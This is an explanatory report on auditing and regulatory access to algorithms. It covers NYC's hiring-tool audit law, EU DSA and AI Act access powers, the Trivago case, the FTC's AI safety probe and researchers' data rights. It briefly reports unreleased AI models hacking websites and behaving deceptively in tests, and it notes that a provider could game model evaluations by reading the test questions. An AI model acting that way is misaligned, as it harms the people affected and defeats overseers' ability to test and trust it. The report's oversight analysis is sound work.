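The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject every applicant over 60, or every applicant with a speech impairment, and still have perfect ratios. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a federal settlement over software that allegedly rejected older applicants.

The impact ratio also does not measure whether a tool can recognise a good candidate. Software that gave everyone a random score would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. Consumer Reports describes a journalist who tested an AI interview app by answering every question in German and scored six out of nine for English.

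An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In another of the city's examples, the tool has a ratio of 0.98 for women and at least 0.84 for every racial group, but 0.79 for Native American women. They are only 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could leave out the one ratio below 0.8. Omitting it is statistically reasonable for a group this small, because the tool selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor must still publish the group's selection rate, from which a reader could calculate the ratio. But a percentage is the wrong threshold, because in a data set of a million applicants an auditor could omit a group of 19,000, which is large enough for a reliable estimate.

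Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the calculation excludes them. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months and found 116 audits in 44 published reports. In 83% of the audits, sex or race information was missing for some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and also assesses 25 people of unknown sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 125, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they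 assumed that these people had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

The figures may also come mostly from other employers. Auditors may pool data from several users of the same tool. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own records, but they can make up any share of the pool. If the screening company's 2,000 applicants were part of a pool of 200,000, its ratio of 0.77 would hardly affect the published result. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The figures in reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington were so similar that they probably came from the same analyses.

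An employer without enough records may rely on test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Neither audit could reveal much about how the tool treats real people.

### Few audits, and mostly good results

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find employers' audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, restaurants or warehouses.

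| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students often gave up after clicking through more than 15 pages. In some of the statements they found, employers said they did not use such tools. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its software.

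The published results were remarkably good. Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so there were 13 different reports. Of the 386 impact ratios in them, nine were below 0.8. Auditors had used the 2% rule to omit about a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in that 53%. Their collection was also larger and ran a year longer. The low ratios appeared only when auditors divided applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and not when they compared men with women overall.

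Employers may be hiding the worst results. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Wright and colleagues report from the same interviews that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios out of 386. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

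An employer with a bad audit result has a strong reason to keep it private. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report on the interviews, quotes someone who had worked for a vendor: "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight". A single continuing violation of Local Law 144 costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit can cost far more, and the published audit could be evidence in it. An employer could therefore save money by breaking the city's law to hide a possible breach of federal law.

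### What auditors had to work with

The calculation takes little skill, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that getting the data was hard. The vendor often holds the records but, unlike a platform under the DSA, has no duty to give the auditor access to them. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made the data harder to get. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor".

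Some employers had no records of applicants' sex or ethnicity, and a few concluded that they could not be biased as a result. The city's rules forbid auditors from guessing these details, but interviewees said that auditors often inferred them from names. One client had assumed that half the applicants in every calculation were women because about half of Americans are women.

Auditors have a lot of freedom in choosing data. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor may exclude particular periods if the report discloses the choice. One auditor in the interviews said it would be very easy to pick rows from a client's records that gave "stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, but outside researchers could not check because they see only the totals.

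Interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some auditors only wrote the report, while others also advised clients on fixing the problems they found. A few employers had asked another department of their own company to do the audit. Financial auditors work under much stricter rules on independence.

The interviews have limits. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, but not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part, and those who did had services to sell. Most still thought the law was well-intentioned but ineffective, which is surprising from people promoting their own product. They also said the audits gave employees a reason to ask how their company used AI and led some clients to improve their records. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though nobody knows whether its human recruiters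 are any fairer.

### The state's check on the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This approach is poorly suited to hiring software because a rejected applicant who never got a notice has no way of knowing that the employer used a tool. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

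In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line.

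They also looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had found only one. These figures suggest that the department overlooked problems visible to another public body. The figures do not give a citywide rate of non-compliance, because the sample was small and the violations were only potential ones.

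The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reported that the department promised to adopt most of them, and told employers to expect stricter enforcement. DCI sells these bias audits, so it benefits if employers believe that warning, but DLA Piper gave its clients similar advice in January 2026. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described the law as in effect and cited the gaps in enforcement. It also covered a change to Illinois law, in force since January, that prohibits employers from using AI in a discriminatory way, a prohibition that Local Law 144 lacks.

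### Why outsiders cannot measure compliance

Researchers can count some of the employers that have posted audits, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially assists" a decision, and it doesn't have to record its reasons or report them to anyone. The Cornell study found 18 audits among 391 employers. If 20 of those employers used covered tools, 90% would have complied with the duty to publish, but if 200 did, the figure would be 9%.

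Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the problem that a missing audit is not evidence that an employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may have been right. Groves counted about 20 published audits in March 2024 in a city with some 200,000 employers, but many small businesses probably use no hiring software, so those figures don't give a compliance rate either.

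Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website. The table adds the evidence a regulator would need to tell them apart.

| Possible reason | Has the employer broken the law? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No | Its software contracts, or vendors' customer lists |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool | The same, and the date of first use |
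| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Depends on how it uses the output | Instructions to recruiters, cut-off scores, and records of how often recruiters depart from the tool's advice |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool | The date of first use and its dealings with auditors |
| It has an audit but will not publish it | Yes, if it uses a covered tool | The audit itself |
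| It sent the notice by post or email | No, but the audit summary must still be online | Copies of the notices |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, because they must be "clear and conspicuous" | The web address and the date of posting |

The third row is the hardest to settle because a vendor can confirm that an employer bought the software, but only the employer's own records show whether recruiters follow the scores or ignore them. An impact assessment would help by requiring the employer to write down how it meant to use the tool before using it. To check whether an audit is accurate, a regulator would also need each applicant's result, their sex and race where known, and the tool's version number.

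Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before they use a covered tool. Registration would make audits easier to find, but an employer that decided the law did not apply to it would not register. The city would learn more by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare what hiring software it uses, including software it believes is exempt.

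## Regulators' access to company documents, data and models

Local Law 144 gives New York's regulator no special right to see the records that would explain a missing audit. EU regulators have special access rights under both the DSA and the EU AI Act. These rights range from reading reports that companies already have to file to running tests on a company's model. Deeper access gives stronger evidence, but it takes more staff and expertise, and the law often attaches more conditions to it.

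### From filed reports to the model itself

The table lists the powers in order of depth, with the relevant articles. The AI Act has different rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Act entries follow the current wording in the Commission's *Article 74*, *Article 91* and *Article 92*, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

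| Power | DSA: very large services | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read standard documents | Companies send in their risk assessments and audit reports (Article 42) | Full access to the provider's documentation (74) | The provider supplies its documentation on request (91) |
| Request information | Data needed to check compliance (40); information about a suspected breach (67) | Equality bodies can get documents through the supervising authority (77) | Anything else needed to check compliance (91) |
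| Demand an explanation of an algorithm | Its design, logic, functioning and testing (40); also during inspections (69) and monitoring (72) | From companies that the AI Office supervises (75a) | As part of an information request (91) |
| Inspect premises | Yes (69) | Yes, under general EU product rules and, for the AI Office, Article 75a | Not under Articles 91 and 92 |
| Obtain training data or source code | Access to databases and algorithms (72) | All training, validation and test data; source code under two conditions (74) | Source code and the model itself (92) |
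| Test the system | Through access to databases and algorithms (72) | Yes, including at an equality body's request if the documents are not enough (77) | Yes (92) |

Under the DSA, the Commission and the coordinators need no suspicion of wrongdoing to read the yearly reports or to demand data under Article 40, though they must give reasons for demanding data. Article 67 is for suspected breaches, and the Commission can use it to make a simple request or issue a formal decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but it may not answer with false information. It must reply to a formal decision.

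Article 69 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets officials inspecting a company's premises require explanations of its algorithms and data handling and question key staff. The AI Office's inspectors have similar powers and can copy records and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not decide whether it is necessary. However, the AI Office can only enter premises in the EU, and many of the engineers who could explain an American company's model work in California.

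Article 74 of the AI Act gives authorities easier access to data than to source code. If an authority suspected that the screening company's software marked down women, it could obtain all the CVs and past hiring decisions that the company had used to train the software. It could obtain the source code only if it needed the code to judge whether the system met the Act's requirements, and if tests based on the data and documents had proved insufficient. This order makes sense for machine learning because a model usually picks up a bias against women from past decisions, and its code might look much like the code of a fairer product.

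Before the July amendment, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights had the power to request documents directly from companies. Now they go to the authority that supervises AI products, which asks the company if necessary. Companies will deal with fewer officials, but a discrimination case may have to wait for a second authority to act.

Regulators' access goes deepest for general-purpose models. The AI Office may evaluate one if the information it gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Office can ask for, including source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers that host it, and every level of access that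 the provider's own employees have. Evaluators may also ask to change the model's internal state while they interact with it.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and correct the model's answers to those questions alone.

### Penalties for refusing

A very large service that refuses a request under Article 40 risks the DSA's maximum fine of 6% of turnover. Ignoring a formal decision under Article 67, refusing an inspection or disobeying a monitoring order can bring a fine of up to 1%. The Commission can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company answer a formal request or admit inspectors. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the 1% fine could reach €100 million, and each further day of refusal could cost up to about €1.4 million.

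Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model that withholds documents or access faces a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling generally applies to companies that disobey the AI Office over an AI system, and they may also have to make daily payments. National law sets the penalties for most other companies with high-risk systems, within the Act's limits.

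### Which powers are in use

The DSA powers have applied to the first very large services since 2023, and the Commission has publicly disclosed some uses of them, including in its case against Meta. In January 2025 it announced that it had told X to hand over internal documents on its recommender system, preserve documents on future changes to it, and open some of its commercial data interfaces to the Commission. No inspection of premises under Article 69 appears to have become public.

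The power to evaluate general-purpose models is much newer. It took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, and no evaluation appears to be public yet.

Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives the same August date for most of the Act's remaining provisions, but the requirements for hiring software start only in December 2027. Until then, an authority acting under Article 74 would have no high-risk requirements against which to check the screening company's code.

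With some exceptions, the July amendment also made the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems, those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those that are part of a very large service. ChatGPT belongs to both groups, so the Commission will supervise it under the AI Act and the DSA. Under the amendment, however, information collected through these new powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. If the AI Office used the powers to obtain a study of how ChatGPT affects teenagers, the Commission would apparently have to ask OpenAI for the study again before using it in a DSA case.

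### What a targeted investigation found at Trivago

A DSA audit covers all of a service's obligations every year, while an investigator can spend years on a single question. The Australian case against Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, shows how much an investigator can learn that way. Trivago's television advertisements promised "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the website displayed one offer in large green type. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleged that this led people to believe the offer was the cheapest or otherwise the best, but that Trivago chose it mainly by how much the booking site would pay Trivago for each click.

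The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) describes the evidence in the case. In January 2018 the Commission (ACCC) used its statutory power to request information from Trivago, which replied that users had clicked on a green offer in about 20 million sessions over 13 months but had seen the longer list of offers in only 4.7 million. The court also had internal emails, including one in which an employee wrote that font sizes and colours had "a significant impact on user behaviour". Experts for both sides examined the ranking algorithm using source code, written descriptions and data from three dates and four cities.

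The experts agreed that Trivago removed offers from booking sites that paid too little, scored the remaining offers mainly on room price and payment per click, and gave the green position to the offer with the highest score. They disagreed about which of the two factors mattered more.

| Expert | Question | Importance of the payment | Importance of the room price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ACCC's | What explains which offers won on those dates? | 53–59% | About 1% |
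| Trivago's | What happens to the winner if the inputs change? | 34–45% | 46–60% |

Trivago's expert, a Harvard professor, explained the difference by comparing the offers to apartments in his neighbourhood. The apartments all cost about the same because nobody will visit an overpriced one, so people seem to choose by natural light, even though price matters a great deal. The judge did not have to choose between the two methods, because the payment was a very significant factor under both.

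The experts also agreed that a more expensive offer had beaten a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. The winning offer was still within 10% of the cheapest price in 88.7% of listings. When a more expensive offer won, the payment usually explained why. Trivago argued that its algorithm also considered the quality of booking sites' web pages, but it called no employees to explain how, and the judge refused to assume that it did.

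The court found that Trivago had misled consumers about the green offers. It also found that the crossed-out prices beside them, which made the offers look like bargains, had sometimes been for a better category of room. The ACCC proved that Trivago had passed itself off as an impartial comparison service until July 2018, and lost only its claim that this continued afterwards.

An appeal to the Full Federal Court failed. Trivago's final penalty was A$44.7 million, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*. This was less than the fees of about A$58 million that Trivago admitted earning from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest. Trivago also admitted that consumers had overpaid by about A$38 million.

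In a general audit, an auditor who checked whether Trivago disclosed its main ranking factors could reasonably have missed the problem. From October 2017, users who moved the cursor over an information button could read that the ranking took account of "the level of compensation provided by the booking sites". The judge thought this explanation was opaque because it did not make clear that the money went to Trivago or how much it affected the ranking.

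However, the investigation was narrow. A second algorithm decided the order in which hotels appeared, and the judge set it aside because the ACCC had not complained about it. An auditor required to examine all of Trivago's ranking systems would have had to look at both.

### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also investigate AI companies without an AI-specific law, under its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas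 to CBS News, which reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the investigation had begun that summer.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

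The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC may have asked for marketing materials because hacking a stranger's website does not obviously deceive the developer's customers. If a company advertised its models as safe while recording serious failures internally, the FTC could compare the advertisements with those records, much as the ACCC compared Trivago's advertisements with its algorithm. Consumer law would be harder to use against a company that had made no promises about safety.

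In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

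Lawfare's description seems fair, since a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to treat the framework as optional. But a proper licensing system would publish its criteria, and The Information reported in early November that the administration would not release details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). The EU's rules at least specify what access the Commission can demand, who may carry out an evaluation and how a provider can object to the choice of expert. Without similar rules in the US, developers cannot know what would lead the government to block a model, and outsiders cannot judge whether the government's tests are any good.

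### Staff and skill

A legal right to a model's weights is of little use to an authority with no staff who can analyse them. The DSA, as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, requires EU countries to give their coordinators sufficient technical, financial and human resources. Under the July amendment to the AI Act, the AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process. Neither law sets a minimum number of staff.

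The Trivago case took a lot of specialist work even though the formula was fairly simple. The ACCC relied on an executive from a data analytics firm, who at first had to reverse-engineer the algorithm because he did not have the weights for each factor. Trivago's expert had those weights and substantial help from a consulting firm. A general-purpose model is much harder to evaluate because no formula with a few inputs explains its answers.

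The AI Office can hire outside experts and, when it finds a breach by a company whose AI systems it supervises, recover its costs from the company. Independent experts are hard to find because some of the people best qualified to test advanced models have recently worked for the companies that build them, or sold them testing services. Before the Commission appoints someone to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts they have had with the model's provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

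Smaller authorities may struggle even with documents. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission asked for changes to an EU note on Article 77 so that equality bodies could "obtain, understand and use" the documents they receive. A discrimination lawyer, for example, may not know whether the screening company's table of error rates is reassuring.

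### Trade secrets

Companies generally cannot use trade secrets as grounds for refusing regulators access, though trade secrets are a greater obstacle for vetted researchers. For regulators, trade secrets mainly limit what they can do with the evidence afterwards. In the Trivago case, computer experts testified in closed court, and the judge tried to keep confidential details out of his published reasons. He could still publish the percentages that mattered, so readers could follow his argument without learning the exact formula.

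Under the AI Act, if the Commission accuses a provider of a breach, a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file, while the provider gets versions with other companies' secrets removed. This compromise protects the right to a defence, but the public sees less than either group. When a regulator closes a case without a decision against the company, the public may never learn whether the regulator found nothing wrong or failed to examine the right evidence.

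### Knowing what to ask for

A formal request has to specify the information the regulator wants, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the company's records. The ACCC asked how many consumers had clicked on Trivago's "More Deals" button. Trivago did not record that figure, so it provided its data on how often the list of deals was visible instead. A less cooperative company could have replied only that the data did not exist.

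Regulators can learn from impact assessments and audit reports which records exist. TikTok's assessment describes its "dispersion" of similar videos, so the Commission could request every experiment TikTok had run on dispersion. That request should uncover the reported comparison with a control group. An audit report can be even more useful, as when FTI's report on X pointed the Commission to the data-risk assessment that X did not show its auditor. The Commission can demand that specific document, and X's inability to supply it would also be evidence.

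A regulator can also use what an auditor was unable to conclude to decide what to investigate. KPMG could not confirm that TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the audit period, so an investigator could start by asking for the record of changes to those settings. New York's regulator has much less information to start from, because an employer that considers itself exempt leaves no document for the regulator to follow up on.

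Reports are least helpful when a company leaves out a risk entirely. Readers of TikTok's published DSA assessment could not have learned of its internal study of night-time use. A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for a list of all internal studies on a subject, such as minors' sleep, and then choosing which ones to read. The company would still compile the list, but it could be fined for supplying incomplete information if it left a study off.

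## Researchers' access to company data

Outside researchers, rather than regulators, do much of the work of finding out how platforms affect people. For years these researchers relied on data that companies chose to share, and companies have been sharing less. Boutopoulou (2026) gives two examples in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended academics' free use of its API, the interface through which software can request data in bulk. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow posts on Facebook and Instagram.

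Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to access data that anyone can see on a service, and a separate right to access data that only the company holds.

| | Public data (Article 40(12)) | Non-public data (Article 40(4)) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, comments and view counts | What individual users saw, results of experiments, moderation records |
| Who decides | The company | The Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company is established |
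| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated to a research organisation |
| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Record so far | Varies widely between companies | No approvals by mid-September 2026 |

Both rights apply only to very large services and only to research on systemic risks in the EU. A labour economist could not use either right to get the scores that the CV-screening company gives applicants.

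### Public data

Researchers may need a special right of access even to posts that anyone can read. A researcher who suspects that hundreds of accounts are spreading the same false story, for example, needs a huge number of posts in a form that software can search. The company is the obvious supplier, and it also decides who gets them. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, researchers must apply to the company directly, and the regulator cannot make the request for them.

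Companies have used this discretion very differently. According to a post on Snurblog, the blog of the media scholar Axel Bruns, X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. Some platforms also demand information on their forms that Article 40 does not require. According to a policy brief from the think tank interface, academics and civil society faced significant hurdles in the early days of this right, and the Commission had asked 17 platforms how they were complying.

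Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit organisation that studies elections, took X to court after X refused its application for data access. DRI wanted to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference around Hungary's 2026 election. On 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ordered X to give DRI access to its public data through the API until 30 June, without a quota. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for DRI and for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the legal group that helped to bring the case, describe it in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*.

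DRI had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long. German courts grant urgent orders only to applicants who act quickly, usually within a month or two of learning about the problem. The second time, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

The court first had to decide whether it could hear the case. EU rules normally require people to sue a company where it is established. For X, that is Ireland, where litigation is expensive and losing can ruin a research project. The lower court in Berlin had dismissed the case because of this rule. The higher court overruled it, treating the refusal of data as a tort, a civil wrong for which people can sue elsewhere.

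X also argued that only individuals could be researchers, that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims, and that its data protection measures were inadequate. The court rejected all three arguments. It accepted that DRI's plan to collect six months of public posts, from before and after the vote, was proportionate to the research. Most importantly, it held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce without waiting for the Commission.

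Other German courts often follow higher courts, but neither they nor courts elsewhere in the EU have to follow this ruling. The order also covers only one project, so the next researcher whom X turns down would still need a lawyer, an urgent deadline and enough money to risk losing the case.

The Commission can act for all researchers at once, but it takes longer. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing access to public data. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that, according to the decision, X accepts only 4.7% of the requests it receives. This is consistent with a rejection rate of about three quarters if X leaves many of the remaining requests unanswered.

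The decision also gave X 90 working days to submit an action plan for its advertising repository and researchers' access. The European Board for Digital Services has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether it is good enough. X has asked the EU's General Court to overturn the decision. The challenge does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it, so X still has to open its data in the meantime.

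### How a researcher gets non-public data

Suppose a psychologist at a Belgian university wants to know whether TikTok's "dispersion" of similar videos reduces the number of dieting videos that 14-year-olds see. She cannot find this out from public data, which does not show what appeared in individual teenagers' feeds. She needs records of what a sample of teenagers watched and, if possible, the results of TikTok's own experiments.

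Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a researcher in Belgium who wants data from TikTok applies through an online portal to the coordinator in either Belgium or Ireland, where TikTok has its EU base. If she chooses the Belgian coordinator, it makes a first assessment and forwards the application to the Irish one. Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission, 2009) treats a forwarded application as an application to the Irish coordinator, which makes the decision in either case.

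She has to meet seven conditions:

1. She belongs to a research organisation. An employment contract can prove this.
2. She is independent of commercial interests relevant to the project.
3. She discloses who is funding the research, how much they are paying and for how long.
4. She can keep the data secure and confidential. A letter from her university can confirm that it has suitable facilities.
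5. The data, and the period they cover, are necessary for the research and proportionate to it.
6. The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.
7. She will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

The fifth condition would probably take her the longest. If she asked for every video that every Belgian teenager watched over three years, the regulator would want to know why a sample of 5,000 teenagers over three months would not be enough. If the data are available elsewhere, she must explain why that source is inadequate, for example because it is unreliable. Since she wants personal data, she must also state her legal basis for using them and show that she has assessed the risks to the people concerned.

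The first condition excludes many people who study platforms, including most journalists, because they do not work for a research organisation. Civil-society groups can qualify if they carry out scientific research to support a public-interest mission, according to Recital 97 of the DSA. An applicant does not have to live in the EU.

If a researcher studying TikTok meets the conditions, the Irish regulator makes her a vetted researcher and sends TikTok a "reasoned request". Under the legal text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, this status covers only the research described in her application, so she would need to apply again for her next project or to compare TikTok with Instagram. The request specifies the data, the start and end dates of access, and the conditions for using the data. The regulator publishes a summary in the portal, so other researchers can see which kinds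 of request succeed.

TikTok can ask for an amendment on two grounds. If it says it does not have the data, the regulator checks whether this is true and whether the problem is permanent. If it says sharing the data would create a significant vulnerability in its security or in the protection of its trade secrets, the regulator considers how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. TikTok must also propose another way to give the psychologist what she needs. Under the Commission's rules, commercial considerations are not automatically a reason to withhold data, though they can justify stricter conditions on how researchers use it.

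If TikTok disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The deadlines below apply if TikTok uses every step.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| TikTok asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| The regulator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
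| TikTok asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | At most 40 working days |

These add up to about 33 weeks, ignoring public holidays, and the regulator can extend the first step. TikTok can also go to court at any point. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, a company that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may need to appeal under Irish law as soon as it receives the request, because the time limits are short.

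The regulator decides how the psychologist will see the data. TikTok could send her a file of harmless totals, but viewing records of individual 14-year-olds would probably have to stay in a secure processing environment, a computer system where she can analyse the data but not copy them. The operator must give each researcher a personal login, record what they do and provide enough computing power for the project. TikTok must supply whatever she needs to understand the data, including a codebook and a changelog. Unless the request allows it, TikTok cannot stop her from using standard analysis software or require her to delete the data by a certain date.

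A researcher who gets access to company data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) must publish her results, which the European Commission hopes to use in enforcing the Act. Other academics may find the results hard to check because she cannot share the data with them.

### The first year of applications

The DSA began to apply in full on 17 February 2024, but researchers could not use its right to non-public data until the Commission's detailed rules took effect 20 months later. By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported that a Commission official said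 at the time that no researcher had obtained any data, but that national regulators were getting closer to approving the first requests.

The coordinators had still not approved any applications four months later. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a lecture that Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, gave on 16 September. Weller described the coordinators as major gatekeepers that examine each application closely and put researchers through several rounds of questions before even considering approval.

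By then, 80 working days had passed since the May count, apart from public holidays. The coordinators must therefore have rejected each of the 49 applications, postponed a decision on it or returned it as incomplete. No public figures show how many applications had each outcome.

According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), the Irish regulator was then responsible for 15 of the 25 very large services, so much of the work falls to it. Interest was high before the procedure opened, with 116 researchers responding to the survey.

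In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi explain why their team's application for data was rejected. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks, so the subject was clearly relevant. The team asked for public posts that were hard to collect because of faults in TikTok's API, and for non-public material such as reported posts, data on shares outside the platform and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines.

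A group of researchers applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Failed | The documents were not in an official language of Ireland |
| Independence from commercial interests | Failed | Too little detail |
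| Disclosure of funding | Apparently met | |
| Security and confidentiality | Failed | Not enough proof |
| Necessary and proportionate data | Failed | The team had not justified the data or the period enough |
| Research on systemic risks | Apparently met | |
| Free publication | Failed | The team had not explained what it could publish without exposing personal data |

Some of these objections matter much more than others. A regulator releasing sensitive records should want proof that the recipients can protect them. But nobody seriously doubted that three full-time university employees worked for universities, and a translation would have solved the problem. The applicants had no detailed guidance from the Irish regulator, which published its first guide in the same month it rejected their applications. The rounds of questions that Weller described are slow, but they should give later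 applicants a chance to correct such mistakes before a decision.

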